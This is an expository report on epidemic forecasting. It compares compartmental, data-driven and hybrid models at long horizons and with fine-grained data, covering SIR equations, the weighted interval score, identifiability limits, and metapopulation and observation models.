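# Compartmental, data-driven and hybrid epidemic forecasts: long horizons and fine-grained data

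## The two families of epidemic model and how their forecasts are scored

Epidemic forecasting estimates how many people will catch a disease, enter hospital or die of it over the coming weeks or months. Health agencies use the estimates to allocate staff and beds and to time vaccination campaigns and restrictions. Most forecasting models belong to one of two families. A compartmental model divides the population into states such as susceptible, infectious and recovered, and forecasts by solving equations for the flows between them. A data-driven model learns what tends to come next from past counts, and often from other signals such as wastewater samples or phone mobility, without using equations for transmission. Hybrid models, which are more recent, combine transmission equations with a learned component.

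### Compartmental models

The simplest member of the family is the SIR model. For a population of N people, of whom S are susceptible, I infectious and R recovered, it consists of these equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\frac{SI}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\frac{SI}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

The transmission rate β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everybody were susceptible. Usually only a fraction S/N is susceptible, so one infectious person infects βS/N people a day, and all infectious people together infect βSI/N, who move from S to I. The recovery rate γ is the fraction of infectious people who stop being infectious each day, by recovery or death, so the average infectious period is 1/γ days. Multiplying β by this period gives the basic reproduction number, R0 = β/γ, which is the average number of people one case infects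 in a fully susceptible population.

For example, in a city of a million people, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2 per day give R0 = 2. When 1,000 people are infectious and almost everyone else is susceptible, about 400 people catch the disease each day and 200 recover, so the epidemic grows. Once S has fallen to half a million, each infectious person infects only 0.2 people a day, which equals the recovery rate, and the number infectious starts to decline. Compartmental models can therefore predict a peak without data from an earlier one, which accounts for much of their reputation at long horizons.

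The model requires assuming that everyone mixes equally with everyone else, that immunity is complete and permanent, and that N stays fixed. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *MP-PINN*, point out that treating a whole country as susceptible was impractical early in the COVID-19 outbreak. They instead estimate N from the data, along with β and γ.

Two variants of the SIR model recur in the forecasting literature. The SEIR model adds an exposed state for people who are infected but not yet infectious. R0 is still β/γ, as in *The mathematics of multiple lockdowns*, but the delay slows the growth of the epidemic. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (Rama, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives COVID-19 an average of 3.7 days in the exposed state and 2.5 days in the infectious state. The SIRS model adds a flow δR from recovered back to susceptible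 to account for waning immunity. *Demographic buffering* treats SIR as the special case where δ is zero.

To forecast with any of these models, a modeller needs values for the rates and for the number of people in each state today. Modellers usually adjust these values until the model's curve matches the reported counts, then run the equations past the last data point. Surveillance systems report cases, admissions or deaths, but almost never S, so the modeller has to infer some of the starting values.

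### Data-driven models

The plainest data-driven forecaster is an autoregression, a formula that predicts the next value of a series from its own recent values. With two lags and made-up coefficients, one for weekly hospital admissions might read:

$$y_{t+1} = 20 + 1.4\,y_t - 0.5\,y_{t-1}$$

A computer picks the three numbers that minimise the squared errors on past weeks. If admissions were 200 the week before last and 240 last week, the forecast for this week is 20 + 1.4 × 240 − 0.5 × 200 = 256. Feeding that back in gives 258 for the following week, then 254, then 246. The forecasts briefly continue the recent rise, then fall gradually towards a long-run level, which is 200 for these coefficients and reflects the typical size of the series in the weeks used for fitting. The formula does not account for how many people are still susceptible.

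Other data are easy to add because each covariate gets its own term and coefficient. The survey *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2022) describes autoregressions that use rainfall and humidity to forecast up to four weeks ahead. Forecasting a range instead of a single number is not much harder. The forecaster can use the spread of past errors or fit a separate formula for each quantile (for example, the value that the outcome should fall below 10% or 90% of the time).

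Gradient boosting replaces the weighted sum with a long sequence of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the previous ones. This lets the model represent thresholds and interactions, for instance that a jump in emergency visits means more in November than in May. Neural networks can represent even more complex relationships by passing the inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Training adjusts all the weights together, and there are often many thousands of them. A recurrent network reads the series one week at a time and updates a running summary as it goes. Other networks match the current influenza season to the most similar past ones, or link regions through travel between them.

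Data-driven models are flexible, but they need a lot of training data. Rodríguez and colleagues mention a recurrent network that forecast COVID-19 cases from search trends early in the pandemic. Its developers attributed its fluctuating performance to the small amount of training data.

### Strong priors, bias and variance

In machine learning terms, the SIR model has a strong prior because its builders fix most of what it can produce before they see any data. An SIR model with a constant β produces a single wave regardless of the counts it is fitted to. A large neural network has a weak prior and can produce nearly any curve.

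Statisticians describe this trade-off by splitting a model's expected squared error into bias squared, variance, and noise that no model could remove. If we refitted a model to many reports of the same epidemic, each with different random errors in the counts, variance would be how much its forecasts differed from one report to the next, and bias would be how far their average was from the truth. The constant-β model has few numbers to fit, so its forecasts vary less than a large network's, but if a lockdown halves transmission, they will be wrong in the same direction every time, and more data from before the lockdown won't help. The network could represent the lockdown's effect if it had been trained on enough lockdowns, but it would learn mostly from noise if it had only 35 daily counts from the start of a wave, which is what Nguyen and colleagues had for each Italian region in their tests.

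Models from either family can fall at either end of this trade-off. The autoregression above has three coefficients and is about as rigid as an SIR model, while a compartmental model whose β may change every week is very flexible. Su, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* that letting n parameters vary over T time steps raises the number of quantities to estimate from the order of n to the order of nT. So when a compartmental model beats a neural network in a test, the reason may be its transmission equations or its smaller number of free parameters.

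### Forecasts, projections and horizons

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, while a projection is about what would happen under stated assumptions, such as the number of hospital admissions next spring if 60% of people wear masks, or if 20% do. (Usage varies. Rodríguez and colleagues use "forecast" for both and reserve "prediction" for the single most likely course.) The distinction matters for scoring because only a forecast can be judged directly against the outcome. If admissions are twice the projected figure, the model may have been bad, or mask-wearing may have been nowhere near 60%.

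During the COVID-19 pandemic, people often confused projections with predictions. In *Machine learning for data-centric epidemic forecasting*, Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues (2024) write that early media coverage featured both, reaching six months or more ahead, and that many proved badly wrong and public trust suffered.

A forecast's horizon is how far ahead it extends. Organisers of forecasting exercises have usually asked for forecasts up to four weeks ahead, so this report calls horizons of up to four weeks short and anything beyond that long. Long horizons include eight weeks in one test of a hybrid model, 97 days in the Italian tests, and half a year in the media coverage discussed above. Evidence about forecasts eight weeks ahead may not apply to forecasts six months ahead.

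### Hubs, baselines and the weighted interval score

A forecast hub collects forecasts from many teams, in one format, before the outcome is known. The longest-running American example is FluSight, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run since the 2013–14 influenza season. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) describes how teams submitted weekly forecasts of influenza hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead for the whole country, every state, Washington DC and Puerto Rico. Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, which were the median and the endpoints of 11 intervals, the narrowest meant to contain the outcome 10% of the time and the widest 98%. Submitting before the outcome is known prevents teams from tuning their models to it and forces them to use the provisional counts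 available that week, two safeguards that retrospective studies often lack.

CDC also enters a baseline, a simple forecast that any serious model should beat. Its median for all four weeks is last week's count. To set the range around that median, CDC takes all past week-to-week changes in that state, both as they happened and with the sign reversed, smooths them and rules out negative admissions.

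Scoring a set of intervals is less obvious than scoring a single number, since a forecaster can always be "right" by giving a huge range. The standard answer comes from Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. Take an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α. Its interval score is its width plus a penalty for any miss:

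$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K such intervals with the median m:

$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

A lower WIS is better. Suppose a forecast has a median of 100 admissions and one 80% interval, from 70 to 150, and 180 people are admitted. α is 0.2, so the interval score is 80 for the width plus 10 × 30 for the miss, or 380. Multiplying this by its weight of 0.1 gives 38. The median was off by 80, and half of that error is 40. The sum, 78, divided by 1.5 gives a WIS of 52.

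A bolder team with the same median and an interval from 90 to 115 would have scored about 72. If 110 people had been admitted, the bolder team would have won, with 5.0 against 8.7. The score rewards narrow ranges only when they are right. It is also "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The score is in the units of the data, and for a forecast that gives a single number it is the absolute error.

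The WIS also gives credit for being close to the outcome, which not every score does. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts with means of 60 and 80 for a count that turns out to be 190. The older logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to 190 itself, and it ranks the lower forecast first because that forecast is more spread out. The WIS ranks the higher forecast first, with a score of 87.8 against 103.9 (lower is better). That ranking seems better for someone counting hospital beds, though Bracher and colleagues accept that the harsher logarithmic score may be suitable where a single bad miss would do serious harm.

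Hubs usually report a relative WIS, in which the baseline scores 1 and lower scores are better. They also publish coverage, the percentage of the time that a forecast's intervals contain the outcome. Beating the baseline is a modest standard. Mathis and colleagues found that in 2022–23 the FluSight baseline's 95% intervals had only 79% coverage one week ahead and 70% four weeks ahead. Even a basic quantile autoregression beat the baseline.

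Relative scores are also hard to compare between studies. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting from wastewater, calls the WIS the field's de facto standard but uses an autoregressive model as its baseline, so a relative score of 0.9 there does not mean the same as 0.9 in FluSight. Large states have large errors that can dominate an average, so CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* computes its scores from the logarithms of the counts. Forecasts for distant weeks can also dominate an average, and Bracher and colleagues advise looking at each horizon separately.

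### The common view of the two families

Many researchers hold that compartmental models are more reliable at long horizons, that data-driven models are more accurate over the next few weeks, and that combining them should give both strengths. *EINNs* (Rodríguez, Cui and colleagues, 2022) gives perhaps the fullest statement of this view. It says that statistical and machine-learning models have used new data sources to improve forecasts dramatically one to four weeks ahead, but that longer-term forecasting "remains the province of mechanistic epidemic models", which have only a limited capacity to use such data. Nguyen and colleagues write that SIR-type models are "particularly effective for long-term forecasting" because they contain known dynamics, but that their fixed parameters make them less accurate in the short term. They describe deep learning as stronger in the short term and weaker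 in the long term. The view is still current. Rama and colleagues repeat the part about short-term accuracy, and Su and colleagues warn that deep-learning models may give physically inconsistent forecasts at long horizons.

These similar statements make different claims. *EINNs* illustrates long-term use with the question of what will happen if schools close, and an answer to that is a projection. Su and colleagues warn about stability, meaning whether the forecast stays plausible and, for example, never shows more people infected than live in the country. A plausible forecast can still be badly wrong about the date and height of the peak. Only *MP-PINN* comes close to saying that compartmental models are more accurate at long range. Both *EINNs* and *MP-PINN* make the claim near the start, as the reason for building a hybrid, before presenting any tests of their own.

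As a claim about accuracy, the view can be tested. If it is right, compartmental models should have lower scores than data-driven ones beyond the fourth week and higher scores before it, and a good combination should beat both at either range. Hubs test the short-range part every week of the influenza season. The long-range part is harder to check because CDC's forecasting exercises have typically stopped at four weeks, as Rodríguez and colleagues observe in *EINNs*.

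## What the equations guarantee at long horizons, and what they do not

Compartmental models have a good reputation at long range because of a few properties of the SIR equations that can be derived with some algebra. The equations limit the size of an epidemic and ensure that it ends. The date of the peak is less certain because it depends heavily on rates that are hard to estimate early on. All of the derivations must be modified if those rates change during the epidemic.

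### Why an SIR forecast stays bounded

The right-hand sides of the three SIR equations sum to zero because everyone who leaves one state enters another, so S + I + R always equals N. No state can go negative, since each outflow is proportional to the number of people in the state it drains and stops when that state is empty. The number of infectious people therefore never exceeds the population, even with unrealistic values of β and γ.

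The supply of susceptible people also runs down. Writing s and i for the susceptible and infectious shares of the population, the equation for infections becomes:

$$\frac{di}{dt} = (\beta s - \gamma)\, i$$

Nobody returns to the susceptible state in this model, so the susceptible share s can only fall, and the growth rate of infections, βs − γ, falls with it. Infections grow while s is above γ/β, which is 1/R0, and shrink after that, so they peak exactly once, when s reaches 1/R0.

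Dividing this equation by the one for s removes time from the problem:

$$\frac{di}{ds} = -1 + \frac{1}{R_0 s}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad i + s - \frac{\ln s}{R_0} = \text{constant}$$

Gog and Hollingsworth (2021), in *Epidemic interventions*, use this constant to get both the height of the peak and the final size of the epidemic. At the start almost everyone is susceptible and almost nobody infectious, so the constant is very nearly 1. Putting s = 1/R0 gives the largest share of people infectious at once:

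$$i_{\max} = 1 - \frac{1+\ln R_0}{R_0}$$

At the end i is zero. If z is the share of the population that ever caught the disease, then s = 1 − z, and the same equation becomes:

$$z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z}$$

*Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* derives this formula more intuitively. If zN people catch the disease and each exposes R0 others on average, each resident is exposed an average of R0z times. If the exposures are random, a resident escapes all of them with probability e^(−R0z). This probability equals the share of residents who escape, so 1 − z = e^(−R0z). The equation has no simple solution for z, but repeatedly substituting into z = 1 − e^(−R0z) finds it quickly. With R0 = 2, starting from z = 1 gives 0.865, then 0.823, then 0.807, and eventually settles at 0.797.

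Neither formula contains the recovery rate on its own, or the number of people infectious at the start. Faris (2021) writes in *The SIR model of an epidemic* that R0 determines everything about the solution except the timing. *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models* derives a version of the final-size formula for a more realistic model with further states, including hospital and intensive care, and the hospital rates do not appear in it. However, *Mathematical models of SIR disease spread with combined non-sexual and sexual transmission* (2016) points out that the usual derivation fails if a person's chance of infecting others depends on when that person fell ill. Seasonal changes in transmission create this dependence.

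### A worked example

Suppose people recover at a rate γ of 0.2 a day, R0 is 2 (so β is 0.4), and 0.01% of the population is infectious on day 0, with everyone else susceptible. The number of infectious people at first grows at a rate of β − γ = 0.2 a day, doubling every three and a half days. Extrapolating that growth to day 60 multiplies the starting number by e¹², or about 163,000, giving 16 times as many infectious people as there are in the whole population.

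The SIR forecast stays close to the exponential for about three weeks and then falls below it. On day 30 it has 3.5% of people infectious instead of 4.0%. The infectious share peaks at 15.3% on day 45, and the epidemic ends after 79.7% of people have caught the disease. That is more than the 50% needed to stop infections growing, because the people infectious at the peak go on infecting others. The difference, 29.7% of the population, is called the overshoot. *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model* (2023) proves that the overshoot cannot exceed 29.84% in this model, whatever R0 is.

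Now suppose the forecaster knows the recovery rate but could be wrong about R0 by 10% in either direction. The table gives the share of the population that has caught the disease by each date.

| Day | R0 = 1.8 | R0 = 2.0 | R0 = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 30 | 3% | 7% | 18% |
| 45 | 20% | 49% | 71% |
| 60 | 55% | 74% | 83% |
| 120 | 73% | 80% | 84% |

On day 45 the outer columns are 51 percentage points apart. By day 120 the gap is 11 points, and it hardly changes after that.

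Two processes produce this pattern. While infections are growing, a small error in the growth rate compounds. If growth stayed exponential, an R0 of 2.2 would give 3.3 times as many infectious people on day 30 as an R0 of 2. Depletion of susceptibles has already trimmed that ratio to 2.6 by then, and it eventually pulls all three epidemics towards similar totals. The error, counted in people, is therefore greatest at middle horizons, around the time of the peak. (As a ratio, the gap in the number infectious stays wide, but by day 120 that number is below 0.05% of the population in every column.)

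Most of the forecast error comes from timing. The peak comes on day 39 with the highest R0 and on day 55 with the lowest, so on day 60 the mildest of the three epidemics has the largest share of people infectious, at 10.6% against 6.3% and 2.9%. A hospital manager who overestimated R0 would have too few beds ready that day. Halving the initial number of infections leaves the height of the peak and the final size almost unchanged but delays the epidemic by about three and a half days.

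The final size is also more sensitive to R0 when R0 is close to 1. Raising R0 by 10%, from 1.1 to 1.21, increases the final size from 18% to 33%. Values this low are common for seasonal influenza. Ben-Nun, Riley and colleagues (2019), in *Forecasting national and regional influenza-like illness for the USA*, typically obtained values between 1.1 and 1.3 when they fitted SIR-type models to American data.

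All three forecasts in the table are stable at every horizon, since they always stay between zero and the whole population. This does not guarantee that they are accurate on day 45. They agree well on day 120 partly because it is easy to agree once all three predict that the epidemic is over.

### What an early curve reveals about the parameters

The example assumed that only R0 was uncertain, and only by 10%. Early in a real outbreak the uncertainty is usually greater, because quite different parameter values produce the same curve. Infections initially grow at a rate of 0.2 per day whether β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2 or β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, but R0 is 2 in the first case and 3 in the second, and the final size is 80% in the first and 94% in the second. Until the number of susceptible people falls appreciably, forecasters cannot tell the two cases apart from counts of infectious people. This is a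 problem of identifiability, which is whether the available data can single out one set of parameter values.

Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, simulated an epidemic in a population of 10 million with β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07, so that R0 was 3. They added random errors to the daily count of new infections, estimated both rates from the noisy counts, and repeated this 1,000 times. The difference β − γ was nearly constant across the estimates, so the growth rate was well determined. But the estimates of R0 ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the data continued until over half the population had caught the disease. By the final-size formula, those two values imply that 76% and 99% of people, respectively, eventually catch it. The errors were large, with a standard deviation of about 32,000 infections a day against a true peak of roughly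 290,000, and smaller errors would narrow the range.

Melikechi and colleagues fitted the model to New York City's reported COVID-19 cases from 29 February to 14 March 2020, assuming that the city detected 5% of infections. The best fit had β = 4.82 and γ = 4.22 per day, which gives an R0 of 1.14 and an implausibly short average infectious period of under six hours. The fitted growth rate of 0.6 per day did match the rise in reported cases, but testing was expanding quickly at the time, and the fit treated all of the rise as transmission.

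Clinical studies can help by measuring how long people stay infectious, which gives the recovery rate. The recovery rate, the growth rate and the susceptible share are together enough to calculate R0.

The initial susceptible share is often unknown. In *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023) treated it and both rates as unknown, and asked how much more probable the true values of various quantities should become with each day of data. After five days, the true growth rate was more than 25 times as probable as before. R0 and the final size took much longer to learn. The peak's timing and height fell in between. Their true values were over 20 times as probable by the time the peak arrived, which is late for a forecast of the peak. In the table above, the final size looked easier to forecast than the timing because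 everyone was susceptible at the start. That advantage would largely disappear if the share of people already immune might be 10% or might be 40%.

Under-reporting causes the same difficulty. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) shows that if a surveillance system detects a constant fraction of infections, the detected cases follow an SIR model with the same β and γ but a population smaller by that fraction. A forecaster who doesn't know the fraction doesn't know this effective population size, N, and both the peak and the total scale with it. The paper proves that any unbiased estimate of N needs on the order of N^(2/3) observations, or about 10,000 for a million people. An SIR epidemic doesn't produce that many until around two-thirds of the time to its peak in new infections has passed.

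Baek and colleagues also conclude that β and γ are easy to learn, which seems to contradict Melikechi and colleagues, but the two papers assume different data. The proof by Baek and colleagues assumes that the forecaster sees every recovery as it happens, while the simulations by Melikechi and colleagues provide only new infections, which is closer to what health agencies have.

### Forecasting a turning point in Spain

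Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) gave the best-known demonstration of these limits on real data in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*. They extended the SIR model with a confined state to represent Spain's first COVID-19 lockdown. Susceptible people enter confinement at rate q and leave it at rate p, which covers essential workers and people who break the rules. As confinement takes hold, the effective reproduction number falls from R0 towards R0 × p/(p + q). Infections peak and die away if this limit is below 1, but if it is above 1, growth slows for a while and then continues exponentially at a lower rate. The curve bends in both cases, so a bend in the reported numbers does not show that a peak is coming.

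Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spain's active cases from 1 to 29 March 2020, using a Bayesian method that produces a range of parameter values consistent with the data instead of a single best set. The model matched the past data well, but its 95% interval for the future ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. Only 26% of the fitted parameter sets led to a peak through confinement, and the date of that peak varied widely.

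Active cases in fact peaked around 18 April. This doesn't make the 26% wrong, because the forecast assumed that conditions would stay as they were, and Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended. It does show how little could be predicted from a month of data. Even with counts up to 9 May, after the peak, the predicted date on which active cases would drop below 1,000 was spread over about three months, centred on the end of October.

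Better surveillance would not have removed the problem. Castro and colleagues generated error-free data from their own model and fitted the same model to the growing phase, but the possible trajectories still diverged. In the study's preprint, *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020), the true parameters ruled out control by confinement, yet the fit put the probability of control at 3%. Adding data points did not always narrow the forecast.

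To make their equations solvable, Castro and colleagues assumed that infections remained few compared with the population, and so left out the depletion of susceptibles. In the full equations, depletion would eventually stop the growth in the other 74% of cases. But that limit would be tens of millions of infections, in a country of some 47 million people that had recorded fewer than 100,000 cases, so it did not help in deciding how many intensive-care beds to open in April.

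Simple growth curves without compartments have similar trouble with turning points. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* applied one to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto and could detect the three turning points only five to ten days after each happened. In Brazil's Zika outbreaks of 2015–16, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that projections of the final size stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

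### When transmission changes

So far β has been constant, or has changed once through a lockdown that the model represents explicitly. Over several months β rarely stays constant. People reduce their contacts when hospitals fill up and resume them later, schools close for the holidays, and new variants can spread more easily than old ones.

In the worked example, where R0 is 2, suppose that on day 30 people reduce their contacts enough to cut β by 30% permanently. Gog and Hollingsworth's formulas for an intervention partway through an epidemic then give a peak of 6.1% infectious instead of 15.3%, and a final size of 54% instead of 80%. A constant-β forecast made on day 29 with perfectly known parameters would have overestimated the final size by about a quarter of the population, even though the table above shows small errors at the longest horizon. It would also have missed the second wave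 that could follow if contacts later returned to normal.

Letting β vary over time improves the fit to past data, but the forecaster still has to supply its future values. A long-range forecast therefore depends on predicting behaviour, policy and viral evolution, which the SIR equations do not model. A modeller who assumes future values of β instead of predicting them is making a projection.

If immunity wanes, as in the SIRS model, the susceptible share climbs back after a wave, so infections can grow again. The number of people infected at any one time still cannot exceed N, but the model now produces a series of waves instead of one. If the rates are constant, these waves shrink towards a steady level of infection. With R0 = 2 and a recovery rate of 0.2 a day, the later, smaller waves come about 270 days apart if immunity lasts a year on average, and about 380 days apart if it lasts two.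 The first wave provides little information about how long immunity lasts, because few people have lost it by the time the wave ends. Modellers have to estimate the duration from later waves or from studies of reinfection.

Births also replenish the susceptible population, which is why childhood diseases used to return in cycles. In the model of *Characterizing the dynamics of rubella relative to measles*, rubella typically has a cycle of five to six years, and a higher R0 shortens it. For measles, *Seasonality and the persistence and invasion of measles* finds that the cycle depends on the transmission rate and how strongly it varies over the year. Vaccination acts like a lower birth rate and also changes the cycle, so a pattern learned from decades of data can stop applying.

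Seasonal variation can also make the equations chaotic, which means that two almost identical starting states lead to courses that drift apart until one is no help in predicting the other, although both remain within the same bounds. The plain SIR model is not chaotic, as Castro and colleagues note, and its errors stop growing once susceptibles run short. Adding a seasonal β and a steady supply of new susceptibles can make it chaotic. Dalziel, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2016), in *Persistent Chaos of Measles Epidemics in the Prevaccination United States*, attribute such chaos to a small change in the seasonal pattern of transmission. When the system is chaotic, even a forecaster with the correct equations and rates could not date an epidemic many years ahead without an impossibly exact count of today's susceptible and infectious people.

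### Running a data-driven model forward

A typical data-driven model does not track how infections deplete the susceptible population. When a forecaster runs one many weeks ahead by feeding its predictions back in, most or all of its inputs are soon its own earlier predictions, and its mathematical form determines the path of the forecast.

The simplest autoregression shows the possibilities:

$$y_{t+1} = a + b\,y_t$$

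If b is greater than 1 and the series is rising, the forecast grows without limit. Fitted to the first three weeks of the worked example, this formula would multiply infections by about 4 every week and, by day 60, roughly match the exponential forecast of 16 times the population. If b is exactly 1, the forecast follows a straight line, which eventually falls below zero if it slopes downward. If b is between 0 and 1, the forecast levels off at a/(1 − b), as the two-lag formula for hospital admissions did at 200. A model that uses the value from the same week last year will tend to repeat last year's pattern.

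Gradient-boosted trees build their predictions from averages of past outcomes, so they can hardly predict a wave much larger than any in the training set unless the forecaster transforms the data. Neural networks don't extrapolate by such a simple rule. In simulated epidemics, some have fit the training data almost perfectly but become inaccurate soon after the training period ended.

Adding equations for transmission doesn't always avoid these choices. The hybrid model built by Su and colleagues splits past infections into a trend, a seasonal part and a remainder, and uses them to set the rates in an SIRS model. Beyond the last observation, they have to assume values for all three, so they extend the trend as a straight line, repeat the last seasonal cycle and hold the remainder at its past average. The SIRS equations keep the forecast within bounds, but much of its timing comes from the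 straight line and the repeated cycle.

It is easy to keep a data-driven forecast within bounds. A programmer can cap it at the size of the population, or have the model predict logarithms so that counts never turn negative. Carrying the last observation forward for a year is more stable than any SIR model. The SIR equations add a reason for infections to turn down, based on how many people have already caught the disease. A fitted growth curve such as the logistic also turns down, but only because its formula requires it to. Castro and colleagues point out that logistic and Gompertz curves cannot represent an epidemic that slows without stopping, as happened during the months-long plateaus in Spain and Italy.

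The average of past seasons is a good forecast when seasons are regular. Influenza in temperate countries peaks every winter, and the average reflects the combined effect of weather, school terms and returning susceptibility, so forecasters don't have to estimate each one. Ben-Nun and colleagues tested their SIR-type models against such an average during CDC's 2016–17 forecasting challenge. The national curve was nearly identical to the average of past seasons up to the first week of January, and it peaked in the average week. During those early weeks, the SIR-type forecasts kept predicting too much illness because the models treated early growth as exponential, which is rarely right at the start of an ordinary season. Over the whole season, their national forecasts beat the historical average one week ahead but not two, three or four weeks ahead.

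The peak was unusually high, though. Influenza-like illness accounted for 5.1% of clinic visits, compared with a historical mean of 4.4%, and the SIR-type forecasts came within half a percentage point of the true figure two weeks beforehand. As a compromise, Ben-Nun and colleagues also filled in the weeks not yet observed with values from past seasons and gave these less weight when fitting the SIR model. This helped in 2016–17, which mostly followed the usual pattern. But when they repeated the test over seven seasons, the models that linked regions through travel did better on average without the borrowed values. In the middle of the season, when years differ most, the best SIR-type model clearly beat the historical average.

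## Why compartmental models use little fine-grained data, and how much such data helps

Forecasters can now use daily counts of emergency visits by county, virus levels in sewage, insurance claims, symptom searches and mobility data from phones. Some compartmental models use billions of data points, so the common view that only data-driven models can make use of such detail is too strong. But compartmental models can use detailed data only through their transmission equations, which usually requires extra assumptions or parameters. The resulting improvement in a forecast depends heavily on the kind of data.

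### What a basic model leaves out

If emergency visits in Ohio rose by 30% last week, an autoregression can include the rise as one more term. The SIR equations have no term for it, so the modeller has to translate it into a higher estimate of I or β.

The equations also treat everyone in a compartment as identical. Suppose a city of a million people consists of two halves that never mix. β is 0.6 per day in the first half and 0.2 in the second, and γ is 0.2 in both. If 1,000 infectious people all live in the first half, they infect about 600 people a day. If they all live in the second, they infect about 200. A single SIR model with the average β of 0.4 gives about 400 in both cases, because I is only the total number of infectious people. Knowing every patient's address would not change this model's forecast.

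Averaging also makes the long-run forecast less accurate. R0 is 3 in the first half of the city and 1 in the second, so the final-size formula gives 94% infected in the first half and almost nobody in the second. That is 47% of the whole city, but the averaged model gives 80%. Real neighbourhoods mix, so the error is smaller than in this extreme case.

### Splitting the population multiplies the parameters

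The obvious repair is to give each group its own compartments. A susceptible person in group a then catches the disease at a rate that depends on infections in every group b:

$$\lambda_a = \sum_b \beta_{ab}\,\frac{I_b}{N_b}$$

A model with n groups has n² transmission rates β_ab, which means 256 rates for 16 age groups. Contacts are mutual, so if infection passes equally easily in both directions, 136 of these rates determine the rest. Treating each of the roughly 3,000 counties in the United States as a group requires about 9 million rates, and splitting each county into 16 age groups raises this to about 2.3 billion.

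Case counts cannot determine that many rates. A year of weekly counts from 3,000 counties is 156,000 numbers, or one for every 58 county pairs. Most of the counts are also small, and small counts vary more in proportion to their size, because random variation in a count is at least about its square root. For a state with 900 admissions a week, that is about 30 admissions, or 3%, while for a county with nine it is three, or a third. And because neighbouring counties tend to rise and fall together, it is hard to tell from their curves which one infected the other.

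Modellers therefore take the pattern of contacts from other data. For contacts between age groups, they use surveys that ask people whom they met. For travel between places, they use commuting records or phone locations. *Exploring infectious disease spread as a function of seasonal and pandemic-induced changes* (2024), a simulation study of Virginia, used phone locations to fill a table of daily trips between 133 counties and independent cities for each of 19 months. Each table has 17,689 entries.

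*A scenario modeling pipeline for COVID-19 emergency planning* (2021) has a typical formula for turning such a table into infections. Leaving out an optional exponent on the number infectious, the infection rate for residents of place i is:

$$\lambda_i = \Big(1-\sum_{j\neq i} p\,\frac{M_{ij}}{H_i}\Big)\beta_i\frac{I_i}{H_i} + \sum_{j\neq i} p\,\frac{M_{ij}}{H_i}\,\beta_j\frac{I_j}{H_j}$$

M_ij is the number of people who travel from i to j each day, H_i is the population of i, and p is the proportion of time that travellers spend away. If a tenth of a county's residents commute to the city and p is one half, 5% of the county's exposure happens at the city's infection rate and 95% at the county's own rate. The trip counts come from data, so the modeller has to set only p and one β per place, or 3,001 numbers instead of 9 million. *Analyzing greedy vaccine allocation algorithms for metapopulation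 disease models* (2025) simplifies this further by using a single infectivity for the whole model and a multiplier for each county's contact rate.

This saving rests on the assumption that trips are proportional to risky contacts. Vahedi, Karimzadeh and Zoraghein (2021), in *Spatiotemporal prediction of COVID-19 cases*, point out that a trip may lead to little transmission where people wear masks and keep their distance.

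### Each signal needs an observation model

The states of a compartmental model are numbers of people, but surveillance systems measure things like clinic visits and virus concentrations. An observation model links the two. A simple one for emergency visits is:

$$v_t = \rho\sum_{k} g_k\, c_{t-k}$$

Here v_t is the expected number of visits on day t, and c_{t−k} is the number of people infected k days earlier. ρ is the fraction of infected people who go to an emergency department, and g_k is the share of those visits that happen k days after infection. With 1,000 infections every day and ρ at 2%, the model gives 20 visits a day. The modeller also has to choose a probability distribution for how the actual count varies around v_t.

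Sewage data need a different observation model, one that accounts for how much virus an infected person sheds on each day of the illness and how much rain dilutes it. Data on searches for "loss of smell" need another, and news coverage can change the relationship between searches and infections overnight.

Reporting delays are a further complication. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, describe how much delays and revisions differed between American COVID-19 signals. Insurance claims arrived three to five days late, and insurers then revised them up or down for weeks in a fairly regular pattern. Results from a Facebook symptom survey arrived after two days and hardly changed. Case counts arrived after one day, but health departments corrected them erratically, sometimes moving a whole backlog of cases to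 earlier dates.

The number of infections can remain uncertain even with more signals. A thousand infections a day with ρ at 2% produce as many visits as 2,000 with ρ at 1%. A second signal with its own unknown fraction can make the trend clearer, but it does not resolve this ambiguity. A survey that tests a random sample of people helps more, because its sampling fraction is known.

An autoregression avoids most of this work. Shemetov and Weber (2025), in *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, describe one that predicts hospital admissions from a weighted sum of two recent weekly values each of admissions and emergency visits. The fitted weights account for the usual delay and the usual fraction of patients admitted, so nobody has to specify these in advance, but the weights will be wrong if either changes.

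### Letting a covariate set the transmission rate

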